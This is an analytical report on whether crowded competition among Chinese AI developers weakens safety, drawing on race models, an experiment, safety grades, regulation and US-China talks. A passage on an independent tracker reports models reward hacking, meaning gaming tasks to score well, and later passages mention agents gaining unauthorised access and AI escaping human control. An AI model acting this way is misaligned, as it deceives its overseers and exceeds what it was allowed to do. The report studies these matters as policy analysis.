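1. There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
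4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ determines how much ability matters. If µ is 4, a very capable team can take every precaution and still beat a weak, reckless one, but at 0.1 recklessness nearly always decides the race.

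The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

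s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Extra teams make the race more dangerous because, as the number of teams n grows, a team loses less by cutting safety but gains just as much.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, and a win at that level is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader takes that much care and no more. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. When µ is at least e, the overall risk is

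1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n).

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = en − e + 1. The risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is less than k, and k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| Importance of ability | What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams | Ten teams |
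|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1 | Nothing | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| µ = 1 | Its own capability | 56% | 68% | 83% |
| µ = 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% | 82% |
| µ = 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| µ = 4 | Its own capability | 5% | 3% | 34% |
| µ = 4 | Everyone's capability | 12% | 22% | 44% |

The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values, so only the pattern is informative. In every row, the risk is higher with ten teams than with four, as premise 4 requires. But adding teams doesn't always add risk. When µ is 4 and teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', up to eight teams can compete with no risk. When teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to four lowers the risk slightly, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to beat three rivals than one.

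Extra teams can also be harmless when capabilities are public. This is probably the closest case to China, where developers publish their models and monthly rankings compare them. The leader's safety then depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a newcomer that everyone knows to be weaker than both changes nothing. On the SuperCLUE ranking in November, ByteDance, MiniMax, StepFun and Xiaomi were all far behind both Moonshot and DeepSeek, so under the model's assumptions those four companies put no pressure on Moonshot. The ten-team column looks worse because the formulas assume that every team is equally likely to be the best.

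### Where the model fits Chinese companies badly

The model has one prize, which goes to the first team to finish. But Chinese developers earn money from every AI model they sell, and a company that comes third this summer can try again in the autumn. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with both kinds of reward. Two players share a market worth 4 units in each round, and whoever finishes first also receives 10,000. The prize averages 100 units a round in a race of 100 rounds, where it matters far more than sales, but only 0.01 in a race of a million rounds, where it hardly matters.

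Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. In the short race, players come to favour unsafe work when the chance of a disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, even though they would do better as a group by working safely. In the long race, when the risk is low, players may instead take more precautions than the risk justifies. Chinese companies that compete for next quarter's customers are closer to the long race. A company whose leaders believe that the first general AI will decide the whole competition is in the short race, even if it sells other products in the meantime.

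Safety also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu and colleagues found much less unsafe behaviour in simulations where a few players competed with many others and most competed with only a few. China's field is uneven in roughly this way, since Alibaba and ByteDance compete in many markets and Moonshot in few. But the simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 players, so they are a weak guide to a field of ten.

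Open release fits the 2013 model even less well. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a security think tank in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose capable models anyone can download. If followers can publish something similar within months, winning is worth less, so developers have less reason to take risks for it. But a developer can't recall published weights, so a fault that testers missed stays in circulation. And in the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas any Chinese developer could release a dangerous system. Ten developers with the same small chance of a serious failure would have about two and a half times as many failures as four, even if none felt pressure from the others.

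The number of competing teams is also hard to define for one country, because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as with one another. If the four Chinese contenders in the middle count merged into one company, it would still have three American rivals, all ahead of it.

### An experiment with pairs of players

People may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20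 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they tied.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their own earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had done so in half the rounds. The last two columns of the table show each player's average earnings if both always made the same choice, calculated from the game's rules for a race of nine rounds, the average length.

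| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always played safe would earn more than eight times as much as two who never did, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safer at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The 60 and 90 per cent groups hardly differed (Cohen's d of −0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small). The 10 per cent group, which they added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others (d of 0.32 and 0.34).

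The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This estimate came from an exploratory analysis. In the type of regression the researchers had planned beforehand, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

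The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates suggest the opposite pattern, since those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Falling behind may well encourage risk, but the rival's previous choice was a better predictor in this experiment.

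Every participant had one rival, so the experiment can't show whether ten developers race harder than four. It suggests that two are enough for careless behaviour to spread. The number of developers could still matter through imitation, because a larger field is more likely to include one that cuts corners first. For that to happen, developers would have to copy whichever rival is most careless, not just the one closest to them. An experiment with groups of two, four and ten could test this.

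### The timing of releases

People often cite clusters of launches as a sign of racing. Five Chinese companies launched models between 15 and 24 October 2026, and five had done so within eight weeks that summer. A company that brings its launch forward to match a rival may well cut its final tests short.

But with ten companies, releases sometimes cluster by chance. If each company independently released a model every 60 days, five or more would launch in about 1.5 per cent of ten-day periods. A year has 36 such periods, so the chance of at least one cluster like October's would be above 40 per cent, and higher if the ten days could start on any date. Companies may also choose the same weeks for harmless reasons, such as a conference or the end of a holiday.

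American companies also release models in clusters. The July issue *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covers new models from OpenAI, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Meta. In November, *AI #195* (Zvi) described new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max appeared at about the same time. Release dates are also weak evidence about testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, in the middle of a cluster, but only after a limited preview that the US government had requested so that it could assess the model's abilities. Showing that rivalry shortens testing would require knowing when each company finished training a model and what it did before release, and Chinese companies seldom publish either.

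### What developers publish about safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of how developers handle safety. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven experts graded nine companies. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A and 0 to an F. The table shows each company's overall score and its scores in three of the six areas.

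| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

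In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies have published one, but the three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral have not. The Chinese companies also failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders.

The Chinese companies did better on current harms, which depends more on how models behave in standard safety tests and on publicly reported incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba came close to OpenAI and Google in this category and scored above Meta and xAI. Chinese and American companies therefore differ much more in what they disclose than in what outsiders can measure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because its evidence is mostly public, it can't easily distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that publishes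 little about it. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire.

The index also leaves out most Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Three companies are too few for firm conclusions, but their scores don't support the idea that thin profits lead to poor safety. DeepSeek, with its high reported margin, has the lowest score of the three, and Zhipu, with its heavy losses, has the highest.

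If having more contenders led companies to cut safety work, grades should fall as companies enter. Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, DeepSeek fell from D to F and Zhipu from D to D−, while Alibaba stayed at D−. But the number of Chinese contenders hardly changed in those months, and xAI also fell from D to F, so crowding in China is an unlikely cause. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

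Concordia AI, an organisation that monitors the risks of leading models, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control stagnated. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI. Pressure to release faster could explain the stagnation, but that explanation would also have to account for companies still finding time to improve their safeguards against misuse. Perhaps they put misuse first because it can embarrass them now, while most of them see loss of control as a distant problem.

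Some of China's most detailed safety work comes from outside the commercial competition. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and published test results alongside it. The article found in 2025 that no Chinese company that had joined an international pledge on safety frameworks had fulfilled it, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

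### Tests of Chinese models

The Chinese government has better information than the public. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, released an evaluation of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably rated worse. CAICT made most of its results anonymous, so customers can't avoid the worst models and companies gain no advantage over their rivals by doing well.

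A state-affiliated think tank later tested models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. In February 2026 CAICT revised its standard safety test to give much more attention to frontier risks. Official testing has thus become broader in a crowded field. Premise 4 doesn't predict this, but it concerns what companies do under competitive pressure, and CAICT doesn't compete with them.

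Independent tests suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how its models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often models reward hack, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's two best models in 4.1 per cent. Open-weight models from Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was one from Nvidia, and xAI's Grok 4.7 reward hacked in 50.9 per cent of cases and Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Yet Google's larger models were the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in a document. Evidently, the same company can release both a very robust model and a very weak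 one while facing the same rivals.

### Rivalry, distance from the frontier or different rules

Two cases count against the idea that a crowded home market is the main reason for weak disclosure. Mistral has no French rival of similar standing, yet it came last. xAI has fewer domestic rivals than Zhipu or Alibaba, yet it scored below both. These cases don't rule out pressure from abroad, which all nine companies face.

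Distance from the frontier fits the grades better. The three companies at the frontier have the three highest scores, and none of the other six scored above a D+. A company with a weaker model has fewer dangerous abilities to test for, and it may assume that the leaders would have found any serious problem first. It may also lack the resources to test. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that several people there blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories with too little computing power for testing, though they also wanted those restrictions lifted and so had a reason to say this. A chip shortage can't explain why none of the three Chinese companies has published a policy to protect whistleblowers, because that requires no computing power.

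Different rules probably explain much of the rest. Developers are increasingly expected under American and European law to publish safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the five American companies published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached. Chinese developers report privately to their regulator by filing a service before launch. Asia Society reports that officials concentrate on politically sensitive content and that laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. A company can therefore do what its regulator asks, and test its chatbot's political answers thoroughly, without checking whether the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

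China's official position is changing, though mostly through guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers open models and catastrophic risks more fully. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but, according to AI Safety in China, gives developers no new binding duties. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the US government's evaluation process of June 2026 is also voluntary. A lack of binding rules can't be the whole reason some developers have no safety framework, since Mistral operates under European law and still has none.

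The clearest evidence that rivalry weakens safety comes from the United States, which has fewer leading developers than China. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is racing in the sense of premise 4, and it took only a handful of companies. It is unknown whether ten would have retreated further. China can't provide the comparison because its developers had published no such commitments, so the same pressure on them would not have been publicly visible.

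## Coordination among many developers under one government

According to premise 5, a shared limit, such as a pause or a testing standard, is easier to keep when fewer developers are competing. Two short calculations show why the number of developers should matter, but both treat the developers as independent. China's developers answer to one government, which could give them all the same order.

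### How numbers make agreement harder

If n equal sellers agree to keep their price high, each has reason to honour the agreement only if it values a yuan of next month's profit at 1 − 1/n yuan or more today. This threshold rises with n because each seller's share of the joint profit shrinks, while a seller that undercuts the rest still takes nearly all of that profit for a month.

The other calculation gives the chance that all n companies comply, which is pⁿ if each complies independently with probability p. The table sets p at 95 per cent.

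| Companies | Lowest d at which the price holds | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 81% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 54% |

For twelve companies to be as dependable as four, each would have to comply with 98.3 per cent probability instead of 95.

The price calculation assumes identical products, enough chips to serve the whole market, a market with no foreseeable end, permanent retaliation, and that everyone notices a breach within a month. The last assumption is reasonable for published prices, but a company that secretly trained a larger model than it had promised might go unnoticed for much longer. If a company that cheats can collect the whole joint profit for k months before the others react, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a delay of three months, four companies need a d of about 0.91, nearly as much as twelve companies that react after one month. Good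 monitoring can therefore matter as much as having few members.

The reliability calculation assumes that a single breach ruins the agreement, but a testing standard can probably survive one. The chance that at least eleven of twelve companies comply is 88 per cent, which is higher than the chance that all four comply in the smaller group. A pause is more fragile, because a company that carries on may overtake the ones that stopped.

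The assumption that companies comply independently of one another fits China worst. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the government enforces a limit firmly and every company complies. If it doesn't, each company independently has a 50 per cent chance of complying. Each company's overall chance of complying is still 95 per cent, but the chance that all four comply is now 91 per cent, and the chance that all twelve do is 90 per cent. The number of companies hardly matters, and compliance depends mostly on whether the government wants to enforce the limit.

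### The industry's own commitments

Chinese companies have made one broad safety agreement among themselves. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the industry ministry's research institute CAICT, published safety commitments signed by seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them as a hostile user would, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and study the risks of the most advanced systems.

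Seventeen companies made these promises, more than even the most generous count of Chinese contenders, so a crowded field can evidently agree on something. But the promises are mostly things that a careful company would do anyway. They don't require a company to hold back a model while its rivals release theirs, and the number of developers should matter most for that kind of promise.

The commitments are also voluntary, and outsiders can check only part of them. A year and a half after signing, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had not published safety frameworks. They may do more in private, but a company that keeps its promises can't tell from CAICT's mostly anonymous test results whether its rivals are keeping theirs. In the price model, long delays in detecting a breach make an agreement much harder to sustain.

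### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

A request from abroad tested whether Chinese developers would accept a stricter limit. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon backed him.

The essay was badly suited to winning Chinese support, because a Chinese developer that endorsed all of it would have endorsed tighter limits on its own access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news site, reports that he called China an authoritarian country that might abuse AI, but also urged the United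 States to seek international limits with Beijing.

Officials and state media replied within days. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the American executives of fearmongering, and an editorial in the state newspaper *China Daily* compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial also claimed that the executives wanted to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) added that the executives' companies were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

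State media have their own reasons to attack American companies, but the accusation about holding China back has some basis, since Amodei openly asked for tighter chip controls. The accusation of insincerity has become harder to defend. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Amodei and Altman said in later essays that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman added that this had created a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily confirm either claim.

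Fewer people from Chinese companies have commented publicly. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which draws on Nikkei Asia, reports that a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models rejected the idea because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a different reason. According to 快科技, he said people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less than Americans do, and that Chinese developers' priority was to catch up. He expected them to reach the same judgement as the American leaders once their technology was advanced enough for them to see the risks for themselves.

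One test of Xu's claim is whether Moonshot and DeepSeek become more willing to accept limits as they approach the frontier. But a company that has just caught up also has more to lose by stopping, and Huawei, which sells AI chips, benefits as long as developers keep building models.

Kanchwala reports that Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, objected that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross such a line. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked strategy institute, opposed a slowdown and said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people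 with vested interests, but he also called for mandatory reporting of incidents.

Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, released 16 models in one month around this time. That does not look like a slowdown, but the total is a weak measure of how fast the frontier moved, because a company can release several versions of a model at once and many of them may be small.

None of these objections depends on how many developers China has. A single national champion that was behind the Americans and short of chips could have given the same answers. The refusals are therefore poor evidence for premise 5. The American side offers slightly better evidence, since three rivals publicly supported the same idea within days. They agreed on a direction but had not yet accepted a common limit that anyone could measure.

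### Filing as a means of control

The Chinese government can set rules for AI developers without waiting for them to agree. Public AI services already have to file with the regulator before launch and then prominently display their model's name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). If the regulator also required providers to pass a test for dangerous abilities before filing, any that didn't would be kept out of the market. The companies wouldn't need to trust one another, because none could gain customers by skipping the test.

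More developers would still mean more work for the regulator, but only in proportion to their number. If a thorough evaluation took one team a month, testing 16 new models in a month would take 16 teams. CAICT evaluated 15 models in its 2025 exercise, so a programme of that size seems feasible.

The regulator has also recognised the danger that worries Amodei most. On 14 September 2026, two days after his essay, an official standards body published an updated safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It warns that AI tends towards recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors with little human help, and that technology might develop beyond human control. The framework is only guidance. China has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

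Filing would not reveal recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't cover models that companies use only internally. A system would help design its successor inside the laboratory, perhaps months before either reached a customer. To control that work, officials would need access to training plans and records of chip use, which the filing process wasn't built to collect.

Local governments also complicate coordination, because a province could own part of a company whose service it reviews. Providers file through their local cyberspace office, which examines the service first, and some provinces invest in AI companies. The national regulator can overrule the local office, but only if it knows what that office overlooked.

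### Action against price wars

The government has acted more directly against involution, or wasteful competition. On 13 February 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation summoned several internet companies and told them to rein in the promotions sustaining their price war. Newsit (2026), a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg report, names Alibaba, Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok), Meituan, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com and Taobao Flash Sales.

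Most of these companies belong to groups that also train AI models, but the order concerned promotions on internet platforms and doesn't seem to have covered AI model prices. The companies named didn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. Tencent attended the meeting and still cut the price of one of its AI models sharply in June, but it wasn't necessarily defying the order.

The regulator plans to go further. At a press briefing on 20 September, its vice-minister, Shu Wei, promised to investigate the costs and inspect the prices of companies that lead malicious price-cutting. He also said that revision of the Price Law would speed up during the five-year plan that ends in 2030, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). 中国网's *如何整治“内卷式”竞争？* (2026) reports that officials had handled 29,000 cases of shoddy, underpriced products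 by the end of August, and that industry associations are to set standards for calculating costs.

Those standards would determine what a rule against selling below cost meant for AI. If an association counted only the chips and electricity used to answer requests, DeepSeek's prices would be well above cost, given its high reported margin. If it also counted research and training, Zhipu's prices would be far below cost, given its heavy losses. Free chatbots would break the rule under either method, unless the association let companies count revenue from advertising or shopping. Shu's measures are aimed at online platforms and manufactured goods, so regulators may never apply them to tokens.

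A minimum price would give companies much of the increase in prices that, according to the price calculation, twelve sellers can hardly achieve alone. They couldn't safely agree on one themselves, because the same regulator enforces competition law. But a minimum price wouldn't slow the race between them. Companies that could no longer win customers with discounts might try to release better models sooner, which could increase the pressure on testing.

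### Limits on overseas access

The commerce ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, both closed and open, according to two of the three anonymous sources for a Reuters report. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), describes meetings between officials and leading technology companies in the weeks before 8 July. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended, as did the state planning agency. Officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as offences under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

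The sources didn't know whether or when the limits would take effect, and two of them said the rules might cover only future models. A group of legal experts had described one possible system in May. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or within China.

The proposal is relevant here because it would impose a shared limit that no developer has much reason to adopt alone. Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing their models, so a company that stopped publishing would lose those users to the others. A government order would make them all stop at once. But the officials wanted to protect Chinese technology, and a developer could obey the order while training its most dangerous model and selling it at home.

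The Chinese and US governments have both shown that they can act quickly against a single company without needing its rivals to agree. In April China's state planner ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In June the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, the model for the general public.

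### What limits the government's control

Lin argues that Washington overestimates how well Beijing can direct the industry. He describes a central government struggling to impose order on a market with about 5,100 AI companies and rival provincial governments. Some provinces would lose jobs and investment under a national limit, so they might enforce it half-heartedly.

This is probably a greater problem for small companies than for contenders. Most of the leading developers are in four cities, so the central government would need the cooperation of only a few local authorities. It can also deal directly with laboratory leaders, as it did when it required some of them to get permission to travel abroad.

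Published weights are harder to control because an order can stop future releases but can't recall weights that are already public. Baidu published the weights of a new low-cost model in November, four months after the reported meetings, so no general ban was in force by then. A narrower rule for frontier models could still exist without having affected Baidu.

Beijing's aims may restrict its use of these powers more than practical difficulties do. Lin writes that the current five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China technologically self-reliant and promotes the use of AI across strategic industries. A government that believes it is behind will hesitate to hold back its own laboratories unless the United States holds back too. In the calculation with a 90 per cent chance of enforcement, the limit held 91 per cent of the time among four companies and 90 per cent among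 twelve. With a 20 per cent chance, it would hold 25 per cent of the time among four and 20 per cent among twelve. Changing Beijing's priorities could therefore do far more to make the limit hold than cutting the number of developers from twelve to four.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the meeting, the two governments said they would keep exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and would set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China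 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next round of talks was due by November.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it was still unclear a week later who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

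Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and were expected to meet in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 20 November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

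Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

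By early December the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Kanchwala reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on what its companies may train or release.

### Two parties or a dozen

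An agreement between Washington and Beijing would formally have two parties, the easiest case in both calculations, but even two parties may fail to agree if each hopes to win. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, said China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks. He thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations currently allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

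Each government can also promise only what it can get its companies to do. Suppose an agreement covers four American and twelve Chinese companies, and holds only if both governments and all sixteen companies comply. If each government and each company independently complies with 95 per cent probability, the agreement holds only about 40 per cent of the time. If strict supervision raises each company's probability to 99.5 per cent while each government's stays at 95 per cent, it holds about 83 per cent of the time. The companies would not have to negotiate with one another, but the two governments would still have to supervise all sixteen.

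How much Beijing would have to check depends on what it had promised.

| Promise to the United States | What Beijing would need to know at home |
|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | Very little, since no company gives anything up |
| Report serious incidents | Which accidents have happened, including those in internal research |
| Test models before release | Which models companies plan to release, and the test results |
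| Keep advanced weights unpublished | Which models are above the limit, and whether anyone has leaked them |
| Pause training above a certain size | How many chips each company is using for training, in China and abroad |

Incident reporting is the most immediate task. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to alert each other. He suggested that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems would probably count. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A threshold based on unauthorised access would produce many more alerts than one based on serious harm,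 because an agent can break into a system without doing much damage.

The number of developers affects the risk of an incident even under a strong government. If each developer had a 5 per cent chance of causing a reportable incident in a year, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent with four developers and 46 per cent with twelve. Companies might also hide incidents from Beijing if they expected punishment, and Beijing then couldn't warn the other developers.

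Open-weight models make reporting harder because people can run them on their own computers, leaving no record with the developer. NDTV Profit, citing *Forbes*, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents, including DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude, to attack as many as 100 organisations. If an attacker ran a downloaded model privately, the victims would probably learn of the attack before the developer did. Beijing would then need reports from hospitals, banks and network operators as well as AI companies.

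A promise to pause training would be the hardest to verify. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies is in data centres abroad. Beijing could order a company to report what it does there, but would need help from the data centre's owner or the host government to check. TechRadar also describes new American restrictions on the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which could reduce this problem by limiting how many chips Chinese companies can rent.

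The list of companies to supervise would also change. Few people would have put Meituan, a food-delivery company, on the list before it trained LongCat 2.0. Monitoring computing power may be easier than monitoring companies. By the earlier rough estimate, the main training run for Kimi K3 would have used 10,000 H100s for three months. Inspectors could look for clusters of that size without knowing in advance which company would use them, although a developer that split its training among several smaller sites would be harder to find.
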